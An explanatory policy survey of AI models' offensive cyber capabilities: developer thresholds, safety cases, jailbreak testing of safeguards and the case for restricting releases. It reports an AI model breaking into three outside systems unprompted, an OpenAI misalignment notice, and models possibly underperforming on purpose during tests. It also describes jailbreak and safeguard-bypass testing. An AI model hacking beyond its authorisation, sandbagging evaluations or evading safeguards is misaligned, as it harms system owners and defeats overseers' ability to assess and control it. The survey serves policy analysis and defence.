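# AI safety and cybersecurity policy: the shared concern about AI models that can hack

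## Hacking, AI models and the two policy fields concerned with them

Hacking means getting into a computer system without permission, or disrupting or damaging one. Policy writers call the ability to do this "offensive cyber capability". Until recently, only people and the tools they wrote had this ability. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, now have a good deal of it too. The strongest can find unnoticed flaws in widely used software, write code to exploit them, and carry out many steps of an intrusion with little human help.

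Two professional communities worry about AI models that can hack. People in cybersecurity policy have worked for decades on defending computers and networks against intruders. People in AI safety started from the fear that very capable AI systems might do great harm that nobody intended. The two fields developed separately, with their own habits and vocabulary, and people in both are now writing rules for the same models.

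### An ordinary intrusion

Victims seldom publish a detailed account of how an attack unfolded. The British Library did so in *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), after a criminal gang called Rhysida broke into its network in October 2023.

An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attackers find out what machines the target runs and which accounts give access to them. They then break into a first machine. The library's investigators traced the earliest sign of an outsider to 23:29 on Wednesday 25 October, on a server that contractors and IT administrators used for remote work. The gang had most likely obtained a privileged user's login details, perhaps through a deceptive email or by trying passwords repeatedly, but it wrecked so many servers that nobody can be sure. The server did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity. The library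 had introduced this for its cloud applications in 2020 but left out servers like this one, partly because of cost. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), blamed the attack's escalation on the lack of multi-factor authentication on an administrator account.

The attackers began moving through the network (lateral movement) three minutes after that first trace. The library's monitoring system blocked some suspicious activity at 00:21. The security manager was alerted at 01:15 and ran a scan, which found nothing. Colleagues checked the logs, saw nothing obviously malicious, reset the account's password and unblocked the account. The library now thinks this intrusion was reconnaissance for the main attack.

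The gang reached its final goal on the Saturday. About 440 gigabytes of data left the network at 01:30, and at 07:35 a member of staff could not log in. The attackers had copied nearly half a million documents, encrypted or destroyed many of the library's servers, and wanted a ransom. The library refused to pay, so the attackers put the data up for auction and later dumped it online. The loss of the servers did the most lasting damage, because the library had safe copies of its digital collections but no working machines to restore them to. It did not have a searchable catalogue again until mid-January.

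A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. The missing identity check was a configuration flaw. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so even a careful user has no patch to install.

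The library's attackers probably didn't need a zero-day. Attackers can also exploit known flaws against users who have not installed the patch. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation was a matter of days, and expected AI to shorten it further.

### Models, agents and safeguards

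A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. An agent is a model given tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and left to carry out a task over many steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence begun at the request of governments, adds that an agent does this with little or no human oversight.

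Researchers measure the danger of such systems in two ways that are easy to confuse. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model, compared with the tools already available. Autonomy is the share of an operation that the model completes without human direction. A chatbot could give a beginner a lot of uplift without ever connecting to a network. A highly autonomous agent might save an expert weeks of work even if the expert learns nothing from it. Testers often test autonomy on a cyber range, a simulated network where an attack can do no harm.

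Developers use safeguards to try to keep models from helping criminals. They train models to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers, monitor use, and check who holds an account. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Some developers also offer trusted access, which lets vetted users work with models, or versions of models with fewer safeguards, that the public cannot use.

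Most of these safeguards do not work for an open-weight model, whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. The developer cannot check users' accounts or monitor their traffic, and a user can retrain the model to stop refusing. In November 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so a developer that held back a dangerous ability could expect open-weight models to have it within months.

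The harm can come about in two ways. One is misuse, in which a person directs a model to do harm. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) gave the example of fairly unskilled criminals who have made money by developing and selling AI-generated ransomware. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that six large AI developers support.

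A model is misaligned when it pursues something that its developers and users did not intend. In September 2026 Google said that one of its AI models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. NBC News and Reuters treated the model itself as the intruder, in stories cited in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). OpenAI has a page headed "Misalignment Reports and Notices", which includes a notice dated 26 August on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Misalignment needs different remedies from criminal use, because checking a customer's identity may stop a criminal but does not stop a model that breaks into a system when no customer has asked it to.

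### The two fields

Cybersecurity policy deals with systems that people already run and assumes that somebody will attack them. Under coordinated disclosure, one of the field's oldest customs, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately, so that the maker can fix it before the flaw becomes public. Companies in the same industry pass warnings to one another through information-sharing and analysis centres. Many governments require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals, to protect their systems and report serious attacks. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, added tools for building and running intrusion software to their control list. Governments also use their purchasing power. In an order reprinted as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13*,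 the president told federal agencies to keep pressing their suppliers to develop software securely.

AI safety policy starts from the model, preferably before anyone uses it. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the field to worries in the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines more capable than people, and about whether their makers could control them. Its early technical work dealt with accidents and treated protection against malicious people as a related but separate subject. Its main tools therefore apply to the model. Testers measure what the model can do. The developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. Someone then decides whether to release the model.

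Cybersecurity has no close equivalent of that last step. Its specialists are used to asking whether a product is safe from attackers, but have much less practice deciding whether its maker should withhold it because of what customers might do with it.

### How hacking entered AI policy

Hacking was an early concern in AI policy, though seldom the main one. In July 2023 several AI companies voluntarily promised the US government that they would test whether their models could help people find and exploit vulnerabilities. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists this promise under "Safety". Its "Security" section covers the companies' promise to protect their own model weights from theft.

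Three months later, President Joe Biden made the concern part of a legal definition in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many kinds of target; and escaping human control by deception.

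A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses, so the definition depended on the model's latent ability. The weapons example was based on how much a model would help a non-expert, which is called uplift. The hacking example had no such condition and was based on automation and the range of targets. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the idea of judging a model by what it could do persisted.

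The next step came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The text sets no threshold for hacking, and uses the word "cybersecurity" only for guarding unreleased model weights. Ministers from 27 nations agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives biological and chemical weapons as examples.

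On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, announced a criminal misuse team, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. By their account, the new name changed the institute's emphasis and its partners in government more than its research.

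A single model made hacking a top concern. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from the general public because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities. Within hours the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in bank executives to warn them. Breaking Defense (2026) described the fear in Washington that models like Mythos could find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in common software and show attackers where to strike. Defense One (2026) reported that the Trump administration's approach to AI had shifted as Mythos emerged, and that the model had driven government discussions about how quickly advanced AI can find vulnerabilities.

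Meserole told Congress that the capabilities behind the alarm should not have come as a surprise. In 2024 an AI agent in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found and patched a flaw in the widely used database SQLite. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days using the models then available, and Google reported about 20 from an agent called Big Sleep. Meserole also cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best models would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, a year later. The leading models of early 2026 scored about 80%, and Mythos scored 93%.

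This is good evidence that the direction was foreseeable, but weaker evidence about how large the step was. A score that cannot exceed 100% has little room to show a jump, and a test of software engineering measures hacking only indirectly. The number of flaws found rose from one to a couple of dozen to thousands, though such counts also depend on how much computing time people spend searching. Meserole's employer also has an interest in progress looking steady and manageable. Still, the NCSC had judged in May 2025 that AI would very likely improve the discovery of zero-days by 2027, so the cybersecurity side had anticipated at least the general trend.

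Defense One called Mythos a cybersecurity-focused model, but Meserole called it a general-purpose model that happened to do extremely well on cyber tasks. The difference matters for policy because, if hacking skill comes with general coding skill, developers cannot avoid it simply by declining to build hacking tools.

### One capability in two vocabularies

The two fields describe automated discovery of vulnerabilities differently. The NCSC's analysts described it in the familiar terms of attackers and targets. They called it AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development, and expected it mostly to help attackers do what they already did, faster and on a larger scale. They worried about a divide between systems whose owners keep up with the threat and the many whose owners do not. Under Biden's order, the same capability was a property of a model. It was one of the capabilities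 that could put a large general-purpose model in a special class, regardless of who owned the model or how secure the world's software was.

Security specialists and AI model testers ask different questions about the SQLite flaw. A specialist wants to know how serious it is, how many devices run the affected version, and how soon a patch will reach them. A tester wants to know whether the agent found the flaw unaided, whether it could manage a harder target, and whether it would do the same for a malicious user. The model keeps its skill after the patch is released, so the tester still has a problem to deal with when the specialist's work is finished. In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda drawn from interviews with people in industry, government and research, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) complain that the people who assess technical capability, strategy and policy work in isolation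 from one another.

Shared words make the gap between the two fields harder to see. Lin and colleagues would keep "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for defence against deliberate attack. Bengio and colleagues define the safety of an AI system to cover malicious misuse as well as malfunction, and keep "security" for resistance to technical interference. If a criminal tricks a model into writing ransomware and uses it to lock a hospital's files, that is a failure of AI safety under Bengio and colleagues' definition. Lin and colleagues would call it a failure of AI security, because someone deliberately got round the model's defences. The hospital would call it a cyberattack and might never learn that a model was involved. Gekker and colleagues point out that "AI security" can itself mean either protecting AI systems from hackers or the consequences of advanced AI for national security.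 The British institute's new name mostly reflects the second meaning.

The two fields also define "incident" differently. NIST, the US standards agency, collects definitions from federal law and guidance in which an incident is an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that breaks security rules or threatens to. Bengio and colleagues describe incident reporting in AI as recording cases where an AI system has failed or someone has misused it in a potentially harmful way. The British Library attack was a cyber incident whether or not AI was involved. If a developer catches a customer planning ransomware and closes the account, that is an AI incident, perhaps before any victim's network is in danger. Google's unauthorised access to three outside systems was both a cyber incident and an AI incident.

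Both fields borrowed the term "red-teaming" from the military, but they use it for different work. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes a cybersecurity red team as staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI red teams mostly look for inputs that make a model misbehave. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) draws on a review in which all the AI teams reported exploiting an AI component, but none reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that a cyber team would do first. A security officer who hears that a developer has red-teamed its model should therefore ask what the team did.

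"Threat" may be the hardest of these words for the two fields to share. In cybersecurity it usually implies somebody with a motive, and the NCSC uses the term "threat actors". Safety engineers in other industries think in terms of hazards, which don't require an attacker. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* treats a threat as one type of hazard and argues that security threat modelling is a poor way to measure harms that arise without an attacker. An agent that breaks into a computer on its own fits neither way of thinking well, because it behaves like an intruder but nobody instructed it to break in. Gekker and colleagues' priorities for new work include threat models for the case in which an advanced AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it.

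## The cyber capabilities that cause most concern

Offensive cyber capabilities range from writing a convincing scam email to taking over the controls of a power station, and AI developers worry about some more than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the rules its member companies have published. Most members worry about uplift, where a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. Most also worry about autonomy, where a model carries out a whole attack by itself.

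### Uplift and autonomy

Uplift raises risk because more people can carry out a given attack, or can do it better, and autonomy raises it because the attacker needs fewer people. An agent that works without an operator can run day and night against many targets, limited only by the attacker's computing budget.

Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group of people the model and another group a search engine and ordinary tools, and comparing how well the groups do. To measure autonomy, they leave an agent alone with a task and see how far it gets.

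A model can easily do well on one measure and badly on the other. When Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, it often got small details of a command wrong. Such a mistake can ruin a long unattended run, but a person using the model as an adviser would just correct it. The opposite case is an agent that lets a team of experts attack far more targets. Rodriguez and colleagues call this "throughput uplift" and use "capability uplift" for a gain in skill.

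Real cases combine uplift and autonomy. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, which suggests a lot of both. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of its tactical operations. The group presumably had skilled people already, so it probably gained mostly speed and volume.

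Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, thinks the field has paid too much attention to autonomy. Its *Offense at Scale* argues that a model changes the economics of an attack as soon as it speeds up the hardest steps, even if a person still directs the attack. Testers who count only completed intrusions will record repeated failures while the model gets better at most of the steps. This is a good argument for testing the steps separately. Full autonomy still matters, though, because the number of people available to direct attacks limits how many can happen without it.

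### The shortages that each capability relieves

Most organisations are safe most of the time because skilled attackers are rare and their time is expensive. The AI capabilities that people most often name as concerns each make a different kind of attacking skill less scarce.

**Finding zero-days** is at or near the top of most developers' lists of worrying cyber capabilities, and nearly every member of the Frontier Model Forum treats it as a major marker. The search can take specialists months. Meta's threshold covers flaws in popular, well-protected software that would take expert teams an average of a month or more to find.

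**Writing exploits.** To use a flaw, an attacker needs code that works reliably despite the target's other protections, and few people can write it. According to Irregular, a shortage of specialists has held attackers back in both exploit writing and vulnerability research.

**Completing a whole intrusion unaided.** An intrusion can require hours or days of attention from an experienced operator, which is scarce. OpenAI and Meta both include complete automation in their thresholds. Meta's is unusually concrete, requiring the model to break into a corporate network that is fully patched and uses multi-factor authentication. Jackson and colleagues objected in January 2026 that this was still improbable and that focusing on it could distract from common techniques, such as phishing, that AI was already improving. OpenAI's conclusion about one of its models eight months later undercut the claim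 that such intrusions were improbable, but the concern about distraction still stands.

**Attacking industrial control systems**, the computers that run pumps, turbines and production lines, ranks high because of the physical damage it could cause. To cause that damage, an attacker needs to understand both the machinery and the software, and few people do. Microsoft's threshold includes destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Magic, a smaller developer, set one of its thresholds at a model that would give a talented computer science undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure, given three months and $1 million of computing. But neither company names industrial control systems specifically, and the Forum's list of commonly tested skills doesn't include them.

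**Running many attacks at once.** A software company with 50 employees has seldom faced an expert intruder, however weak its defences, because the experts have had more valuable targets. Irregular calls this "attacker scarcity". If each attempt takes little money or effort, the company loses that protection. OpenAI ranks this capability high, and bases its lower threshold on removing the bottlenecks to scale. The Forum's members have not agreed on how to compare the danger of thousands of novices each gaining a little ability with that of one attacker gaining a lot.

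**Weakening cryptography.** Very few mathematicians can find a weakness in a widely used encryption or signature algorithm. Such a weakness would affect every product that relies on the algorithm, and replacing it everywhere takes far longer than patching one program. Developers have long used cryptographic puzzles to test models, but none of the company thresholds that the Forum and Jackson and colleagues collected mentions cryptography. Concern about this capability has grown only recently, mainly since Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

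### What the companies' thresholds cover

Developers use capability thresholds to turn concerns about a model into rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, has a single level for hacking. The table shows the wording of both frameworks, along with Anthropic's and Amazon's wording as the Forum recorded it in January 2026.

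| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do | Whom it helps, and compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Not specified |
| OpenAI, Critical (same text, still in use in August 2026) | Find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems with no human intervention, or devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets from a broad goal | Nobody needs to help the model |
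| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 (April 2026) | Give enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Attackers in general, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations (as of January 2026) | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example with new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware or large, stealthy intrusions | Not specified |
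| Amazon (as of January 2026) | Give "material uplift" in finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and in automating the writing and use of exploits | A moderately skilled person, compared with public research and tools |

Amazon's wording is the easiest to test because it specifies a baseline and a person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work. Google's is the hardest, because "severe" and "sufficient" leave nearly everything to the company's judgement. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it before a model reaches the actual threshold. In April 2026 it added a lower tier of tracked capabilities for some risks, but not for hacking.

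*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out a different weakness in OpenAI's High level, which depends on "automating" operations even though AI might greatly strengthen human hackers well before it automates their work. Irregular, a specialist testing firm, describes the level more loosely, as including meaningful help with stealthy intrusions. Outsiders will struggle to predict which models qualify when the firm's description differs from the framework's.

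Anthropic's entry comes from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists cyber operations as a capability to investigate but does not tie it to a required set of safeguards. It was therefore not a formal threshold, and Jackson and colleagues record no risk level for it. They note that a separate Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, does sort AI-enabled cyber offences into tiers. OpenAI similarly has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently from its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the general public went further than version 2.2 would have required, but without a formal threshold, outsiders have no published rule to check such a decision against.

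Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against risk-management practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

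### Models that reached a threshold

OpenAI has made the clearest public decisions of this kind. In December 2025 it said it would plan as though each new model might reach the "High" level of cybersecurity capability. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the models were improving partly because they could work on their own for longer.

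In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model for cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish, but it applied its most extensive cyber safeguards to date. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol High as well.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic use for dangerous actions. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. According to OpenAI, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".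 This is slightly weaker than the framework's phrase, "without human intervention", but OpenAI judged that the model met the threshold.

As a result, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Automated detectors now monitor training and testing that involve tools, and escalate suspicious activity to more powerful systems. If an alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that being monitored.

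The threshold was only one reason for this. OpenAI was also responding to the incident at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, and it had concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework, which it promised to revise. Still, the Astra decision shows that a threshold can lead a company to slow its own work before release, at some expense.

### Looking for the expensive steps

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company needs to know which tests matter. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed starting from what attackers find expensive. They drew on databases of past incidents, the advice of security experts, and more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had collected.

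From this material the researchers assembled seven typical attack chains, the sequences of steps from first reconnaissance to final goal. The paper names only six: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, attacking a website's database, and using a zero-day. The researchers compare the collection to the representative basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, with the cost of an attack to the attacker in place of the price of goods.

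They then looked for bottlenecks in each chain by considering how much time, labour and specialist knowledge each step takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. A step that stops most attackers matters far more than one that is already easy, because an attacker saves almost no effort when AI does an easy step.

The team worked with outside partners to write 50 challenges aimed at those bottlenecks. The challenges were new, so a model could not have seen the answers in training. Each gave an agent up to 30 commands to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now long out of date. It solved 12 of the 50 challenges. It solved 40% of those about avoiding detection but only about 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that other testers had concentrated on exploits and neglected stealth.

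The method connects AI testing to the decisions defenders have to make, which a test score alone does not. It has two gaps. The published results are success rates, so a reader still has to infer how much money or time an attacker would save. And records of past misuse reflect what earlier models were useful for, so they will include few attempts at things no model could yet do, which are what a threshold is supposed to catch.

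### A threshold as a probability

Under most company thresholds, a model has either crossed the line or it hasn't. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that this hides how uncertain the judgement is. They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a probability for each of its possible states, and those probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. New evidence about one variable also changes the probabilities of the others.

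The paper's example is phishing. An employee's chance of falling for a malicious email depends on how well AI can write it and whether the company's filter stops it. The paper gives the structure of the network but not a complete set of probabilities, so most of the numbers below are invented to show how the reasoning works. The two click rates come from an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, in which 54% of people clicked on messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing.

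Suppose that testers think there is a 50% chance that a new model writes at expert level, and that the filter lets 20% of malicious emails through. If the model falls short of expert level, assume that its emails do no better than ordinary phishing. The chance that an employee receives and clicks on a given email is then:

0.20 × (0.50 × 0.54 + 0.50 × 0.12) = 0.066, or 6.6%.

Without the model it would be 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%. If regulators have set the limit at 8%, the model is under it.

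The testers then run a writing test. An expert-level model would pass it 90% of the time and a weaker one 30% of the time. The new model passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it writes at expert level rises to:

(0.50 × 0.90) ÷ (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.75, or 75%.

Using 0.75 in the first calculation, with 0.25 for the alternative, raises the chance of a click to 8.7%. This puts the model over the limit, although the test has not proved that it writes at expert level. Anyone who disagrees can point to the number they dispute, which is much harder with a phrase such as "meaningful uplift".

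The precision can mislead, however. Jackson and colleagues admit that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. A real network would need many more variables and would have to stay up to date. The arithmetic also cannot justify setting the limit at 8% rather than 3%. Jackson and colleagues regard that choice as a hard question for society, because most of the people who bear the risk do not decide on it.

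### When defences change

If the company in the phishing example buys a better filter that lets through only 10% of malicious emails, the risk falls from 8.7% to about 4.4%, well under the limit, even though the model hasn't changed. This is a general problem for capability thresholds, because they describe what a model can do, while the harm also depends on the defences in place, which keep changing. A "hardened target" in 2025 may be an easy one two years later. Finding zero-days might also become a routine part of checking software before release, which would make a model that can do it less remarkable and perhaps less dangerous.

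The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a capability that is advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice. It therefore recommends that developers keep revising the threat models behind their thresholds. These models are the companies' accounts of who might attack, how, and where AI would help them. The Forum says revisions should draw on new test results, incident reports and intelligence about attackers, and should take into account any shift in the balance between attack and defence. It also wants the industry to agree on what "significant" uplift and "state of the art" security mean.

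It is sensible for companies to revise their safety commitments, but they can use revisions to relax the rules. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that several measured risk relative to their competitors. Google, for example, may consider whether rival models are equally capable and less well protected, because releasing its own model would then add little danger. Even if each company's reasoning is sound, the industry could drift towards more risk. A public log of changes and the reasons for them would make that drift easier to spot.

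The other difficulty is how quickly capabilities advance. Google promises to review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if there is reason to. OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months. The Forum sets no timetable. It says developers can explain their thresholds and decisions publicly, but that cybersecurity experts, policymakers and others outside the companies also need to help decide how much risk is acceptable.

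## The case for restricting capable models, and whether restriction can work

A capability threshold matters only if the developer acts when a model crosses it. Many people in AI safety want developers to test every new model before release. If a model could help attackers do severe damage, they want the developer to keep it from the general public, at least until defenders have had time to prepare. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI now offer their most permissive hacking models only to vetted customers.

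The argument for restricting capable models has four premises: some cyber capabilities could cause severe harm, nobody can undo a release, defenders need time, and restriction gives them that time.

### Why restrict a model at all

Exploit prices roughly indicate how much harm the shortage of skilled attackers prevents. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the price of a browser zero-day exploit at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. Such exploits have historically stayed useful for almost seven years after someone privately found the flaw. A model that could write them for the cost of some computing time would give ordinary criminals something that only governments and rich gangs can afford today.

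The severe AI-run attacks that restriction is meant to prevent are still mostly a forecast. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that most successful intrusions result from basic security failings, and that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default login details and exposed services. But people who favour restriction want to act before severe cases appear, so the lack of a disaster to date doesn't count heavily against their argument.

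The claim that nobody can undo a release is true of open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer can never withdraw the copies that people have downloaded. But a developer can switch off a hosted model, which customers reach only through its service. Anthropic did this for all users of two of its models when the US government restricted them in June 2026. Switching them off could not recall any exploits that users had already written, or any answers that rivals had collected to train their own models (a practice called distillation). Still, the claim is a much stronger argument for keeping weights private than for refusing to host a model at all.

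Defenders need time because fixing a flaw takes many people. Someone has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, test it and publish it, and then every user has to install it. Tuncdogan expects new hacking tools to do the most damage before defenders adapt. When easy-to-use attack tools spread in the 2000s, serious defenders adopted them too, and they became standard on both sides.

Lambert (2026), a supporter of open models, reconsidered their cyber risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after "Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026. Emergency responders were reportedly struggling to keep up, but Lambert thought this looked like "the system working", as more people and money went into repairs.

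The last premise, that restriction gives defenders time, is the easiest to test. Anthropic said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that its restrictions had given defenders "a window of time" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious people. Tuncdogan doubted that anyone could contain the capability for long, because OpenAI already had a specialised cyber model and a Chinese security company had reported significant progress with its own system for finding flaws. Supporters of restriction can accept that, since they need only a temporary lead. The value of that lead depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do with it.

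### Showing that a model is too weak

A few years ago, developers seldom needed to restrict a model for its hacking ability, because they could argue that it had too little to be dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make that argument as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

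The template starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. It separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. Nobody can list the new ones in advance, so the developer has to watch for them and be ready to take the model offline. For familiar attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests whether the model can help with the easiest. If it can't, it probably can't help with harder ones.

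One of the template's examples is a person with technical skills but no security training who wants to attack critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model cannot make this person as good at finding and exploiting flaws as a junior security specialist. Testers then:

1. Choose exercises that resemble the real work, such as finding a string of characters hidden in a target system.
2. Measure how well novices and junior specialists do with only an internet search, which sets the score the model must stay below.
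3. Test the model, both as an adviser to a person and as an agent working alone, after trying hard to get its best performance.
4. Have outsiders check the results for mistakes.

Goemans and colleagues also require the developer to list what could make the argument fail, which they call "defeaters". For example, testers under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model does badly on. Attackers might have better tools or training data than the testers. A model might underperform on purpose, though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely in the models of 2024. The template treats each claim as either true or false, and focuses more on gains in skill than on the number of attacks.

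If a model fails the easiest attacks, testers can skip the harder ones, but this shortcut stops working once the model succeeds. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in the eighteen months to March 2026, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. By that summer, the best closed models were finishing a similar exercise more often than not.

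### Showing that the safeguards will hold

Goemans and colleagues distinguish an inability argument, that a model could not do something even without safeguards, from a control argument, that it cannot do so with the existing safeguards. Anthropic now needs a control argument for its strongest models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company released a public version less than three months after saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the timing had a lot to do with growing confidence in the safeguards.

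It is harder to argue that safeguards make a capable model safe than to argue that a model is safe because it can't hack. A model that can't hack still can't after a thief steals it or a user tricks it. Safeguards have to keep working for as long as the model is available, because criminals can keep trying to get past them. If someone publishes the weights, the argument for relying on safeguards fails completely.

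Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests of the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. In over 1,000 hours of testing, an outside contest that rewarded people for breaking the safeguards produced no "universal jailbreak", a method that lets a user work with the model as though it had no safeguards. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful requests. These were single requests, though, and a real attack usually involves a long series. UK AISI made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

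Even after a thousand hours of testing without a success, the true rate could still be about three successes per 1,000 hours, or one every 330 hours, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Ten people working full time would put in 330 hours in a little over four working days. This assumes that criminals are about as good as the testers, but they may be better or worse.

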